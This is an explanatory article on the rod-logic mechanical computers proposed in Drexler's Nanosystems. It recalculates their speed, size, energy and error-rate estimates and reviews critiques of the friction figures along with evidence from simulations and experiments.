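# Drexler's Nanosystems estimates for rod-logic mechanical computers and their use in AI scenarios

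## What Nanosystems proposed and how a rod-logic gate works

Rod logic is a scheme for computing with sliding molecular rods. Each rod is about a nanometre wide (the width of several atoms) and carries small knobs. Where two rods cross, a knob on one can block the other or leave it free to slide. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the scheme in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about atomically precise manufacturing, in which nearly every atom of a product has a specified position. He estimated that a rod-logic computer could carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt, and people still cite that figure when they argue about how far computing hardware could improve. Writers on advanced AI also cite the book as a guide to what a system far more capable than human engineers might build.

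*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). He wrote it in the Department of Architecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as adviser. The thesis first assembles analytical tools for modelling machines with nanometre-scale moving parts, then applies them to computers and manufacturing. The book follows the same order. Its first part covers physical principles such as thermal motion, damage and friction; the second covers components and systems, with the computers in chapter 12; and the third covers how such systems might be developed from the laboratory methods of 1992. The text is now on the web, according to a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*.

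Mechanosynthesis is Drexler's word for building molecules by mechanically guiding reactive parts to chosen sites, whereas in ordinary solution chemistry molecules meet by chance. He mostly had in mind machine parts made of diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded solid that resembles diamond and is mostly carbon, with a surface of hydrogen or similar atoms. The parts need to be stiff because everything in so small a machine shakes at room temperature, and a floppy rod would move out of position.

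### The headline claims

The first chapter opens with thirteen devices and capabilities that, in Drexler's words, "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable". Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, reproduces the list. These are the items that concern computing:

| Claim | The same figure in other terms |
|---|---|
| Logic gates that occupy about 10^-26 m^3 | 10 cubic nanometres, a cube about 2.2 nm on a side |
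| Gates that switch in about 0.1 ns | A ten-billionth of a second per switching |
| Gates that dissipate less than 10^-21 J | Less than one zeptojoule (zJ) lost as heat per switching |
| 10^16 instructions per second per watt | 10^16 instructions per joule, or 10^-16 J for each instruction |
| Cooling of cubic-centimetre systems at about 10^5 W | 100 kilowatts of heat drawn from the volume of a sugar cube |
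| Compact parallel systems of 10^15 MIPS (million instructions per second) | 10^21 instructions per second |

The last three items are consistent with each other, since a machine that runs 10^21 instructions per second at 10^16 instructions per joule draws 10^5 watts, the heat load in the cooling claim. Rintamaki models a gate on a 2024 chip roughly as a cube 24 nm on a side, which has about 1,400 times the volume of Drexler's gate.

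The energy figure predates the thesis. In a newsgroup post titled *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, Merkle (1989) put Drexler's earlier version of rod logic at about 10^-21 J per "lock" operation, which he treated as roughly equivalent to one gate operation.

### One gate, step by step

Mechanical computing long predates electronics. Charles Babbage designed his brass-geared Difference Engine in 1821, and in the 1840s Thomas Fowler exhibited a wooden calculating machine whose sliding rods could each take one of three positions. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, counts Fowler's machine as the first known rod logic. Drexler's rods each take one of two positions, and the crossing of two rods, called an interlock, serves the same function as a transistor in an electronic circuit.

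Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) explains the crossing with the simplest gate, an inverter, whose output rod can move fully only when its input rod has not moved. The two rods cross at right angles, each with a knob near the crossing. While the input rod is at rest, its knob is out of the way, and the output rod can be pushed the full distance. Pushing the input rod first moves its knob into the path of the other knob, so the output rod stops short.

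A second input rod across the same output rod turns this into a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Let a rod that has slid forward stand for 0 and a rod that has stayed put stand for 1. (With the opposite convention the same hardware is a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0.) Either input rod, by sliding forward, is enough to block the output:

| Input rod A | Input rod B | Output rod | Logic |
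|---|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | free, slides | 1, 1 gives 0 |
| stays | slides | blocked, stays | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| slides | stays | blocked, stays | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| slides | slides | blocked, stays | 0, 0 gives 1 |

In Drexler's design, a clock pushes the logic rods using drive rods that move back and forth. A spring connects each logic rod to the drive. One cycle of the gate runs as follows.

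1. The drive pulls on the input rods. A rod that an earlier gate has left free slides forward; a blocked rod stays where it is while its spring stretches.
2. Each input rod that has moved now holds its knob in the path of the output rod.
3. A moment later the drive pulls on the output rod. If the path is clear, the rod slides until a separate alignment knob meets a stop, which fixes its final position. If not, knob presses against knob and the output rod's spring stretches instead.
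4. The output rod carries further knobs, at its crossings with the rods of the next stage. Their position blocks or frees those rods, and the result passes on in that way.
5. The drive reverses. The output rod returns first and the input rods after it, and the stretched springs give most of their energy back to the drive.

In the last step, the machine relaxes each output rod's spring before withdrawing the input rods, so it recovers the energy and stores it in a flywheel for the next stroke. If an input rod withdrew while a blocked output rod was still pressed against it, the output rod would snap forward, and the energy in its spring would become vibration and then heat.

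Any logic function can be built from NAND gates alone, so the rest of the design consists of arranging them. Drexler laid the rods out in grids called programmable logic arrays, which compute a set of logic functions in three successive rounds of rod movement. According to Freitas's summary, Drexler's benchmark processor has about a million interlocks on 100,000 rods, inside a cube roughly 400 nm on a side. Each interlock takes up about 16 cubic nanometres, slightly more than the rounded figure in the opening list.

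### The register, and why clearing it costs energy

A gate loses its result once its rods return to their starting positions, so the machine needs registers, which each hold one bit from one clock cycle to the next. Freitas describes a simplified version of Drexler's register, in which a movable barrier keeps a small ball on one side of a channel to store a 0 or on the other side to store a 1.

To clear the register, the mechanism lowers the barrier. Thermal motion then moves the ball back and forth along the whole channel, and its position soon no longer depends on the old bit. A spring-loaded rod pushes in from one end and confines the ball to the 0 side. To write a 0, the mechanism only has to raise the barrier. To write a 1, an input rod first pushes in from the opposite end and drives the ball back against the spring, and then the barrier rises. Finally, the spring rod withdraws, and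 the machine recovers the energy that the input rod put into the spring.

The cycle unavoidably releases heat when the spring rod squeezes the wandering ball into half the channel. The ball resists as a gas of one molecule would, and the work of compression leaves the register as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 zJ at room temperature. This is the Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that it applies to erasing a bit in any device. Erasure reduces the memory's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. The machine could in principle have extracted the same amount of work earlier, when the ball spread into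 the empty half of the channel. But this would have required a piston on the correct side, and choosing the side takes a second copy of the bit.

Drexler's claimed figure of less than 1 zJ per switching is below this limit, which is possible because the limit applies to erasing information and a rod-logic gate need not erase any. An operation is logically reversible if its inputs can be recovered from its outputs. A NAND that keeps only its output is not reversible, because an output of 1 could have come from any of three input pairs. In the cycle above, though, the input rods are still in position both when the output rod moves and when it returns, so the machine loses no information and the whole movement can run backwards. The remaining losses come from friction and vibration. They shrink as the rods move more slowly, and thermodynamics sets no minimum for them.

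The same trick works for long chains of gates. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes such a "retractile" cascade, in which the machine computes stage by stage and then undoes the stages in reverse order until only the original inputs are left. A conventional architecture erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a retractile one might average fewer than 10^-4. Some erasure remains because the processor must store any result it will use later in a register before the rods retract, and must eventually clear that register to reuse it. Drexler's benchmark processor has about 10,000 registers, one for every hundred interlocks, so even if it cleared all of them on every cycle, it would erase only 0.01 bits per gate.

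### Why rods, and what kind of claim this is

Rod logic is slower than electronics because a mechanical signal has to move atomic nuclei, which weigh over a thousand times more than electrons. The signal travels at about the speed of sound, some 10^4 metres per second in diamond, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. Freitas put the practical limit for mechanical switching at around 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and expected electronic devices of similar size to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Ordinary chips already switch in picoseconds, according to Rintamaki, compared with 100 picoseconds for Drexler's rod logic.

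In the same 1989 post, Merkle pointed to a superconducting device, proposed by the physicist Konstantin Likharev, that would dissipate about a thousandth as much energy per operation as the rod-logic design. The device would have to operate at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the estimate excludes the power for the refrigerator.

Drexler chose rods because he could analyse them. Electronics at the scale of a few atoms depend on quantum effects that were hard to model in 1992, whereas he could model a stiff sliding rod using mechanics, standard models of the forces between atoms, and the statistics of thermal motion. He excluded nanoelectronic devices from the book, a decision that Rintamaki dislikes.

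Drexler called the method "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering" and devoted an appendix to it. Early on, the appendix distinguishes between establishing upper and lower bounds on what technology can do. Proving an upper bound, which no device can ever exceed, means ruling out every possible better design, while a lower bound needs only one design that would work. Rod logic is a lower bound. If the analysis is right, the best computers that physical law allows are at least this good, and some quite different device may be much better. In a sympathetic account, *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo compared the approach to theoretical computer science, which maps what is easy, hard and impossible and leaves the implementation to others. The approach uses simple designs, wide safety margins and mature physics, so that the argument doesn't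 depend on any new discovery.

Several of the book's working rules follow from this aim. Drexler seldom looked for the best design or specified a complex system in full detail. He assumed that any single fault makes a component fail. He preferred false negatives (rejecting a device that would work) to false positives. He also distinguished what "would be" from what "will be", as the preface explains.

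*Nanosystems* contains no forecast of whether or when anyone will build a rod-logic computer. The economist Robin Hanson, an admirer, argued in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013) that working out the consequences of physical law reveals little about how fast people will acquire the capabilities it permits. Drexler's technical conclusions are consistent with technology reaching the limits set by physical law after a few more centuries of steady growth, or after millennia if growth slows tenfold. Hanson's own guess was one to three centuries. He found that Drexler's later writing for general readers often assumed a much more sudden arrival without arguing for it.

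This kind of lower bound also assumes that the parts can be made, and the appendix treats whether a product can be manufactured separately from how well it would perform. In *Technologies and Designs for Electronic Nanocomputers*, a 1996 review for the American research organisation MITRE, Montemerlo, Love and colleagues thought Drexler had made a strong case that mechanical nanocomputers were theoretically possible. But they judged the engineering to be behind that of rival approaches, and asked for a step-by-step plan to fabricate something simple, such as a four-bit machine.

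The margins cover only the losses that the designer anticipated. Leaving out electronics would, if anything, understate the performance of nanomechanical computers, but overlooking a source of friction would overstate it. Rintamaki, who finds the book's mathematics sound enough to be interesting, writes that later study of nanomechanical computing found more modes of friction than Drexler had counted.

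## The calculation of speed, size and energy use, and the dispute over thermal noise

Drexler's figure of 10^16 instructions per joule is for one benchmark processor, a theoretical design in chapter 12 of Nanosystems made up of rods, registers and a drive system. Rintamaki looked for an explicit derivation of the figure but found none, and rated the claim plausible but vague. The component values in Freitas's summary are enough to recalculate the figure.

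### From one gate to a processor

The processor's million interlocks take up about 16 cubic nanometres each, and its 10,000 registers about 40 each. Together they fill a quarter of a cube 400 nm on a side. The rest is for the drive rods, a flywheel and some empty space. Freitas gives the mass as about 10^-16 kg, which implies an average density less than half that of solid diamond. That is reasonable for a machine with moving parts.

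The processor's speed depends on how fast a push travels along a rod. Rintamaki reads chapter 12 as assuming about 1.7 km/s, a tenth of the speed of sound in diamond, so a signal crosses the processor in roughly 0.24 ns. Each rod switches in about 0.1 ns, and a logic array needs three successive rounds of rod movement. A clock cycle of 1 ns leaves time for the rods to move out and back. At one instruction per cycle, the processor executes 10^9 instructions per second.

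Freitas puts the total power at about 60 nanowatts (nW). Most of it can be traced to two sources:

| Where the energy goes | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 10^6 interlocks × 10^9 cycles per second × 0.013 zJ | 13 nW |
| Clearing every register each cycle, at the Landauer limit | 10^4 registers × 10^9 cycles per second × 2.9 zJ | 29 nW |
| Everything else | Remainder | 18 nW |
| Total | | 60 nW |

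Freitas does not break down the last 18 nW. Working registers dissipate somewhat more energy than the Landauer minimum, and the drive rods and flywheel also lose energy to friction. Chapter 12 covers registers in one section and clocking and power supply in another, so these most likely account for the remainder.

Dividing 10^9 instructions per second by 60 nW gives 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, which rounds down to the headline figure of 10^16. Each instruction uses about 60,000 zJ.

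The gates' share is calculated from a loss of 0.013 zJ per gate per cycle, or about 0.003 kT, where kT is the natural unit of thermal energy and equals 4.1 zJ at room temperature. Rintamaki found a figure of 0.05 zJ in the part of chapter 12 on moving rods. The two figures may be compatible, because the processor has ten interlocks for every rod. If 0.05 zJ is the loss for a whole rod, the loss per interlock is 0.005 zJ, and blocked rods, which the book treats separately, could account for the remaining 0.008 zJ. Even if every gate lost 0.05 zJ, the total would rise only to 97 nW, and the efficiency would still be 10^16.

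The registers use more than twice as much energy as the gates, so frictionless gates would raise the efficiency only to about 2.1 × 10^16. Freitas also reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible computing could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, but with a slower clock. On the benchmark's figures, the machine would have to both erase far fewer bits and move its rods more slowly to save that much energy.

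### Packing the processors and removing the heat

About 1.6 × 10^13 of these processors would fit in a cubic centimetre. Running at full speed, they would release nearly 10^6 W of heat, ten times what the book's cooling system can remove.

That system, in chapter 11, pumps a slurry of packaged ice particles in liquid pentane through channels that branch like blood vessels. Rintamaki checked the figures. At 40 percent ice by volume, the particles make the liquid 3.6 times as viscous, and each cubic metre of slurry absorbs 1.2 × 10^8 J as the ice melts. Removing 10^5 W therefore takes about 0.8 litres of slurry per second, all passing through a volume the size of a sugar cube. Rintamaki also noticed that the coolant works at 273 K, the melting point of ice, while the claim in the first chapter is for 300 K.

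At a power limit of 10^5 W, about 1.7 × 10^12 processors can run at once, a tenth of the number that would fit. Together they execute 1.7 × 10^21 instructions per second, which accounts for the book's claim of 10^15 MIPS. Heat removal limits the machine before space does, so its total speed depends directly on the energy lost per instruction.

### How Drexler estimated the losses

Chapter 7 of *Nanosystems* describes ways a moving part can lose energy to the solid around it, several of which involve phonons, the quantised vibrations that carry heat through a solid. Chapter 12 applies the results to the rods.

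| Loss | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Acoustic radiation | A part that pushes back and forth on its housing sends sound waves into it |
| Phonon drag | Thermal vibrations strike a moving part harder from the front than from behind, as rain strikes a moving car |
| Thermoelastic damping | Squeezing a solid warms it; some of the heat leaks away before the solid expands again, so it returns less work than it took in |
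| Phonon viscosity | Strain disturbs the balance among the thermal vibrations themselves, and restoring the balance produces heat |
| Compression of potential wells | Pressing a knob against a stop narrows the space in which it jiggles, much as a piston compresses a gas |

Much of the energy loss behaves like drag in a thick liquid. If the drag force on a rod is γv, where v is its speed and γ is a drag coefficient, then sliding the rod a distance d dissipates an energy of γvd. A rod that takes twice as long to travel the same distance loses half as much energy.

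Merkle's 1989 figure for the earlier version of rod logic, about 1 zJ per operation, assumed a switching time of 50 picoseconds (ps) at 300 K. He noted that slower or colder operation would lower the figure. The later benchmark switches in 100 ps, which by the rule above should halve the loss, yet its figure of 0.013 zJ is lower by a factor of nearly 80. The efficiency claim depends heavily on this reduction, most of which must come from changes in the design, the analysis or what counts as one operation.

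Vibration is a separate source of heat. Drexler's drive rods oscillate smoothly to avoid making the logic rods ring. Sound travels the length of a 50 nm diamond rod and back in about 6 ps, whereas the drive takes around 100 ps to move the rod, so by this rough estimate the rod should follow the drive almost as a rigid body.

### Error rates

Heat also makes rods stretch and shrink at random. If a rod has stiffness k_s, the position of its end follows a Gaussian distribution around its intended position, with standard deviation σ = √(kT/k_s). The rod in the example has a stiffness of about 20 newtons per metre, using the book's value for the elasticity of diamond, so σ is about 0.014 nm. A gate in Drexler's design fails when a rod is displaced by around 0.7 nm. Thermal stretching of the rod alone would almost never move it that far, though the springs and housing also flex, which adds some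 displacement.

The probability of a large excursion x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²), so small increases in stiffness greatly reduce it. Merkle (1991) used this relationship in a newsgroup post, *Reliability of nanocomputers*, to answer worries about the error rate of 10^-12 then associated with rod logic. He explained that 10^-12 was simply the design objective. Making every part twice as large would double the stiffness and bring the rate well below 10^-24. Cooling the original design to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, would bring it below 10^-40. Shortening the rods was a third option, because Drexler's logic element had 16 inputs and 16 outputs, and the stretch between the most distant pair limited its reliability.

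These margins matter because the benchmark processor performs 10^15 gate operations per second. At an error rate of 10^-12 per operation, a single processor makes a thousand errors every second, and the system around it has to catch them all. At 10^-24, it would make one error in about thirty years, but a cubic-centimetre machine with over 10^12 processors would still make more than a thousand per second. Doubling the size of the parts should bring the error rate well below 10^-24, because the distance a rod must stray before it causes an error also doubles. The exponent in 10^-12 then grows eightfold, giving a rate of something like 10^-96. Merkle treated the error rate as a design parameter that engineers could trade against speed and complexity, and the arithmetic supports this, provided that the noise is no larger than thermal stretching.

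### Does thermal noise defeat the design?

The vibrations that slow a moving rod also push a stationary one about at random. According to the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, drag with coefficient γ comes with a random force whose spectral density (its strength per unit of frequency) is 4kTγ. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) used the theorem in reverse, to infer the drag in molecular bearings from the fluctuations in short simulations.

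Critics at first concluded from the theorem that thermal noise would move the rods as far as the error threshold within a single cycle. A calculation for the example rod gives a similar result. Freitas's gate figure implies a loss of about 0.13 zJ per rod per cycle. If the rod loses that much while sliding 1 nm out and 1 nm back at 10 metres per second, the drag coefficient γ is about 6.5 × 10^-15 kg/s. For a free rod of mass m that starts at rest, the random force produces a typical displacement of √(2kTγt³/3m²) after time t. With m at 1.8 × 10^-22 kg and t at 1 ns, this is about 0.8 nm, slightly more than the 0.7 nm threshold.

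But this conclusion fails if the mechanism works as Drexler described it, because the rods are not free. The drive confines each rod while it moves, and at the end of its travel the alignment knob rests against a stop, where the repulsion between atoms is very stiff. The stop also vibrates, and the theorem applies to it as much as to the rod. But the size of the wobble depends only on temperature and stiffness. Greater drag strengthens the random forces but also damps the motion they cause, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel. The same reasoning answers an objection from Drexler's side, that a thousand times more drag would make the random forces about thirty times stronger, which should shake ordinary molecules apart.

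Two objections replaced the first. One is that the design works uncomfortably close to the scale of thermal and quantum noise. The example rod has about 9 zJ of kinetic energy when it switches, while its random thermal motion along the same line averages 2 zJ. By the uncertainty principle, a mechanism that holds a rod to a narrow range and corrects deviations quickly must itself exert a fluctuating force. For a mechanism that holds the example rod to 0.02 nm with a response time of about 10 ps, the minimum quantum force noise is only about six times smaller than the thermal noise that goes with the claimed drag. Mechanical assemblies at room temperature normally have noise far above the quantum minimum, so thermal noise this close to it suggests that the claimed drag is too low. The comparison is informal, though, because it treats the drive as sensing and correcting the rod's position, which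 a fixed stop does not do.

The other objection concerns energy, and it is harder to answer. Even a perfect crystal loses energy when something strains it back and forth, so better manufacturing can't eliminate the loss. Strain changes the frequencies of the crystal's thermal vibrations, or phonons, by different amounts, which briefly leaves some with too much energy for the temperature and others with too little. Collisions among the phonons restore the balance, turning some of the energy of the motion into heat. Physicists call this process Akhiezer damping, and it is the "phonon viscosity" in chapter 7 of Drexler's Nanosystems.

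Engineers express the limit through the quality factor Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in a vibrating part divided by the energy it loses per cycle. In this regime the product of Q and frequency has a ceiling that depends mainly on the material. For stiff crystals, the ceiling is on the order of 10^13 Hz. At 1 GHz, Q can then be at most about 10,000, so each cycle turns at least 0.06 percent of the stored energy into heat. A spring that builds up a force of one nanonewton over one nanometre stores 500 zJ and would lose about 0.3 zJ. The benchmark allows about 0.13 zJ per rod for all losses together. Drexler's estimate is thus roughly what flawless diamond could achieve if there were no other friction.

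A working machine would also have the other kinds of energy loss. Lifshitz (2002), in *Phonon-mediated dissipation in micro- and nano-mechanical systems*, distinguishes losses that spread energy within a vibrating part, such as Akhiezer and thermoelastic damping, from the radiation of energy into its surroundings. Bachtold, Moser and Dykman's (2022) review of nanomechanical resonators also covers losses through the clamps that hold a part and losses at its surface. Rod logic consists almost entirely of small parts with large surfaces that slide against and collide with their neighbours. On this basis, critics put the minimum loss at 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure.

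The direction of that correction is more certain than its size, because the range comes from a general argument about sliding assemblies and a calculation for the actual gate could fall outside it. Surfaces may not always increase the losses. *Akhiezer damping in nanostructures* (Kunal and Aluru, 2011) simulated small structures under nearly uniform strain and found that the surface strongly affected the damping, with Q rising as the structure became thinner. Akhiezer losses also scale with the elastic energy that the machine stores and releases, which a designer can reduce. In Drexler's design, a blocked rod's spring pulls with about ten times the force that moves a free rod. A drive that evened out the two forces would remove much of this loss.

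### What higher friction would cost

The table shows the effect of higher gate losses when the clock stays at 1 GHz and the other 47 nW of the power budget does not change. The last column assumes a cubic-centimetre machine with 10^5 W of cooling.

| Gate loss relative to Drexler's | Loss per gate per cycle | Power per processor | Instructions per joule | Instructions per second in 1 cm^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
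| 1 | 0.013 zJ | 60 nW | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 0.13 zJ | 180 nW | 5.6 × 10^15 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| 100 | 1.3 zJ | 1.3 µW | 7 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 1,000 | 13 zJ | 13 µW | 8 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^18 |

If friction is ten times Drexler's estimate, efficiency falls only by a factor of three, because register clearing accounts for most of the original energy budget. Beyond that, friction becomes the main loss and efficiency falls almost in proportion to it. If the unexplained 18 nW is also friction and grows at the same rate, the efficiencies at 100 and 1,000 times Drexler's loss drop further, to about 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^13. At 100 times, the gates no longer meet the book's claim of less than 1 zJ per switching. At 1,000 times, each gate loses more than four times the Landauer limit through friction alone, and most of the benefit of logically reversible gates disappears.

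The usual reply is that the parts could be made larger or run more slowly. Suppose drag is 100 times higher than Drexler thought and the clock runs at a tenth of the planned speed. The loss per gate is then 0.13 zJ, and efficiency recovers to 5.6 × 10^15 instructions per joule. Each processor draws only 18 nW, so the cooling system can support more than three times as many. They would fill about a third of the cubic centimetre and together execute 5.6 × 10^20 instructions per second, a third of the original total.

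Slowing the rods gives the drive less control over them against thermal motion, because moving a rod the same distance in ten times the time takes a hundredth of the force. Larger parts resist thermal motion better, but they need more power to move and vibrate at lower frequencies, closer to that of the clock. Some version of rod logic should work if the parts are slow and large enough, though it might have little advantage over good transistors. Slowing the clock also saves energy only if friction falls with speed, as drag in a liquid does. Ordinary dry friction between solids hardly changes with speed, and if the rods behaved like that, a slower clock would save almost no energy per operation.

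## Evidence from simulations and the laboratory

Nobody has built a rod-logic gate or measured the friction on one of its rods. Researchers have simulated molecular machines that compute by other mechanisms, and measured nanotubes sliding inside one another. How relevant these results are to Drexler's figures depends on how closely each system resembles his design.

### Friction in a simulated joint

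A part with very little friction takes a long time to slow down, so simulating the slowdown atom by atom is expensive. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, got round this with short simulations. They described a molecular rotor by the equation

dL = −γL dt + σ dW

where L is the angular momentum, γ the rate at which friction damps it, and σ dW a random thermal kick. (The full equation has another term for small energy barriers to rotation, which they could neglect.) The fluctuation-dissipation theorem requires that σ² = 2kTJγ, where J is the rotor's moment of inertia. Even a brief simulation shows the size of the kicks, and the formula converts it into friction.

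The method was first tested on a carbon nanotube turning inside a slightly wider one, where friction is high enough to check the answer. The slowdown over a full nanosecond gave a damping rate of 0.40 per nanosecond, and the fluctuations in the first tenth of a nanosecond gave 0.45.

Their second machine was a diamond rotor of 350 atoms inside a diamond housing. Straight carbon linkages bond the rotor to the housing at both ends and serve as its axle. The rotor hardly slowed in 5 ns. They calculated a drag coefficient (the drag torque per unit of angular speed) of about 2 × 10^-35 kg m^2/s from its fluctuations, 1/120 of the value for the nanotubes. A full turn in 0.06 ns would dissipate about 0.015 zJ. Chemists cannot yet make this 10,345-atom structure.

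The joint has low friction because it turns on single bonds, with no surfaces sliding past each other. Rod logic has sliding surfaces, so the nanotubes are a better guide to it. Dividing their drag coefficient by the square of the inner tube's radius gives a linear drag of about 8 × 10^-15 kg/s for a 5 nm overlap. Freitas's figures imply a drag of 6.5 × 10^-15 kg/s for an entire 50 nm rod. If a rod rubbed against its housing along its full length as the nanotubes do, it would have about twelve times the drag that the benchmark allows, and the processor's efficiency would fall by a factor of three or four. The comparison is rough, because a rod that touched its housing in only a few places would have less drag, but the estimate also leaves out collisions between knobs.

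### Replacing the rods with links

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer that uses the low-friction joint and has no sliding rods. Its basic unit, the lock, consists of two hinged parallelograms connected by a bar. Either parallelogram can lean over, but the angle of the bar then keeps the other from moving. A second unit, the balance, is a bar that the clock pushes at its midpoint. If a lock holds one end still, the other end moves. Locks and balances are enough to make a NAND gate and a memory.

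Turning a joint through an angle φ in time t dissipates k_rd φ²/t, where k_rd is the drag coefficient. For a turn of one radian in 10 ns, which is one clock period at 100 MHz, the loss is 2.4 × 10^-27 J per joint. A lock has several joints and would lose about ten times as much, or 0.000024 zJ. That is over 500 times less than Drexler's 0.013 zJ per interlock, but only about 50 times less if both machines run at 1 GHz. The link design is much bulkier, however. The part of a gate that Merkle and colleagues modelled has 120,695 atoms and fills nearly 400 times the volume of one interlock.

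The figure covers only friction in the joints. Merkle and colleagues note that the clock would have to recover the energy spent pushing joints over their small barriers, that the logic would have to be reversible, and that neighbouring joints might increase one another's drag. They also checked the forces needed to accelerate the parts and found them far too weak to break a bond.

However, they did not include any loss of kinetic energy when the parts stop. Under their own cautious assumptions about how much of the lock moves and how far, the moving parts carry about 18 zJ at top speed, some 700,000 times the friction loss. The cantilevers of atomic force microscopes, which are purpose-built vibrating beams, reach quality factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in ultra-high vacuum at 10 to 100 MHz. At a quality factor of 10,000, a lock would lose about 0.011 zJ per cycle, almost the same as Drexler's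 figure for an interlock. A whole machine would therefore not match the joint's very low loss unless it recovered its kinetic energy far better than these cantilevers do.

### Simulated gates and a half-adder

Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) make the cantilever comparison in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*. They expected logic gates to recover energy less well than cantilevers, so they designed gates light enough that their kinetic energy stays close to that of ordinary thermal motion. In their NAND gate, two tilting input arms push or pull an output arm through a pair of freely turning wings. An external rotating electric dipole drives the gate by turning dipoles on its moving parts.

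To save computing time, Seet and colleagues simulated groups of atoms as beads of three sizes and joined the beads into rigid bodies connected by springs. At room temperature and 1.44 GHz, a single gate made no errors in 120,000 runs. When gates were connected directly, two in a row gave the wrong answer 4.6 percent of the time, and three in a row did so 12.9 percent of the time. They suggest this happened because a chain of flexible parts is softer than any one of them, and because the later gates acted before the signal had fully arrived.

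Operating the gates one after another solved the problem. A chain of four ran at 2.87 GHz without an error in 60,000 runs. The researchers then built a half-adder, which adds two one-bit numbers, from three NAND gates. At room temperature it made no errors in 4,800 runs of each of the twelve possible changes of input. Drexler's logic arrays also move their rods in successive rounds, and these results support that choice. They are only a weak test of his error rates, because about 120,000 error-free runs can rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 but are far too few to test the design objective of 10^-12.

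Seet and colleagues found that the work per cycle fell roughly in proportion to the clock speed, for both the single gate and the half-adder. They also simulated erasing one bit. At slow speeds the work approached kT ln 2, and running the process backwards recovered about the same amount. These results agree with the theory behind reversible computing. The researchers left the energy needed to turn the external dipoles out of their totals, reasoning that one drive could serve many circuits at once.

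The model is much less informative about friction. Seet and colleagues calculated the drag on each part from the viscosity of air, using the standard formula for a sphere in a fluid. Their rigid bodies have no internal vibrations, so the simulation cannot show the phonon losses that critics of Drexler's estimate consider most serious. Hogg and colleagues' simulation includes vibrating atoms, but it models a bonded joint. A comparable simulation of two knobbed rods in a housing would test the 0.013 zJ figure much more directly.

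### Measured friction in nanotubes

Multiwalled carbon nanotubes, which are tubes nested inside one another, are the closest thing in the laboratory to Drexler's sliding rods. Cumings and Zettl repeatedly pulled the inner tubes out, let them slide back, and saw no atomic-scale wear (*Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearing Realized from Multiwall Carbon Nanotubes*, 2000). A commentary in the same journal credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique, according to the Foresight Institute's *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings* (2000).

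Kis, Jensen and colleagues (2006), in *Interlayer Forces and Ultralow Sliding Friction in Multiwalled Carbon Nanotubes*, measured the force between nested nanotubes over complete sliding cycles. They welded the inner tube to the tip of a force sensor and moved the outer tube back and forth inside an electron microscope. A force that opposes motion in one direction and helps it equally in the other dissipates no energy over a cycle, so they looked for friction as a difference in force between the two strokes. In most cycles they found no difference, so friction was below their detection limit. That limit corresponds to a shear stress of 0.05 megapascals or a loss of 0.064 zJ per atom per cycle.

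This limit is too loose to test the benchmark. A 50 nm rod might have about 200 square nanometres of sliding surface. At the limiting stress, it would lose about 20 zJ sliding 1 nm out and back, whereas Freitas's figures allow about 0.13 zJ for all losses. The true friction could be far below the limit, but the instrument could not have detected friction that low.

The experiment was also too slow to detect drag that grows with speed. The nanotubes moved at no more than 100 cycles per second, which over a 20 nm stroke is about 4 micrometres per second, while Drexler's rods travel at around 10 metres per second. The experiment did put an upper bound on ordinary dry friction, which would prevent a slower clock from saving energy. This friction is small, at least for clean nanotubes.

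Kis and colleagues also observed friction caused by defects. The electron beam sometimes knocked atoms loose, which produced friction for a cycle or two before the surfaces healed. In badly damaged tubes, the inner tube caught and released with forces of 0.3 to 3.1 nanonewtons. A catch of 0.3 nanonewtons over a tenth of a nanometre can dissipate up to 30 zJ, far more than the entire energy loss allowed for a rod. Low friction therefore depends on making the surfaces almost perfectly.

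### Mechanical gates at larger scales

*Additively manufacturable micro-mechanical logic gates* (Song, Panas and colleagues, 2019) describes mechanical logic gates built by a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The gates use thin plastic beams that buckle into one of two stable positions, which stand for 0 and 1. The team printed complete NAND gates about 250 mm and 25 mm across. The forces they measured on the larger gate agreed with their computer model.

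At the microscale, Song and colleagues made one switching element, 38 micrometres across, and used laser light to buckle it and flip it between its two positions. Their paper reports only this element at that scale, although Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Researchers look to computing's past to unlock 3D-printed mechanical logic gates* describes a set of printed gates. Song and colleagues thought their equipment could make a gate 100 micrometres across, and roughly estimated that it would run at megahertz speeds.

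The working gates confirm that stiff and flexible parts can carry out logic without electronics, but that part of Drexler's argument was never disputed, and the experiment does not test the rest. The microscale element is about 15,000 times wider than an interlock and works by bending. The lasers could push with up to 50 piconewtons, and pushing that hard over one micrometre takes 50,000 zJ, or about 12,000 kT. At such energies, thermal noise could not flip the switch, and a loss of 0.013 zJ would be undetectable.

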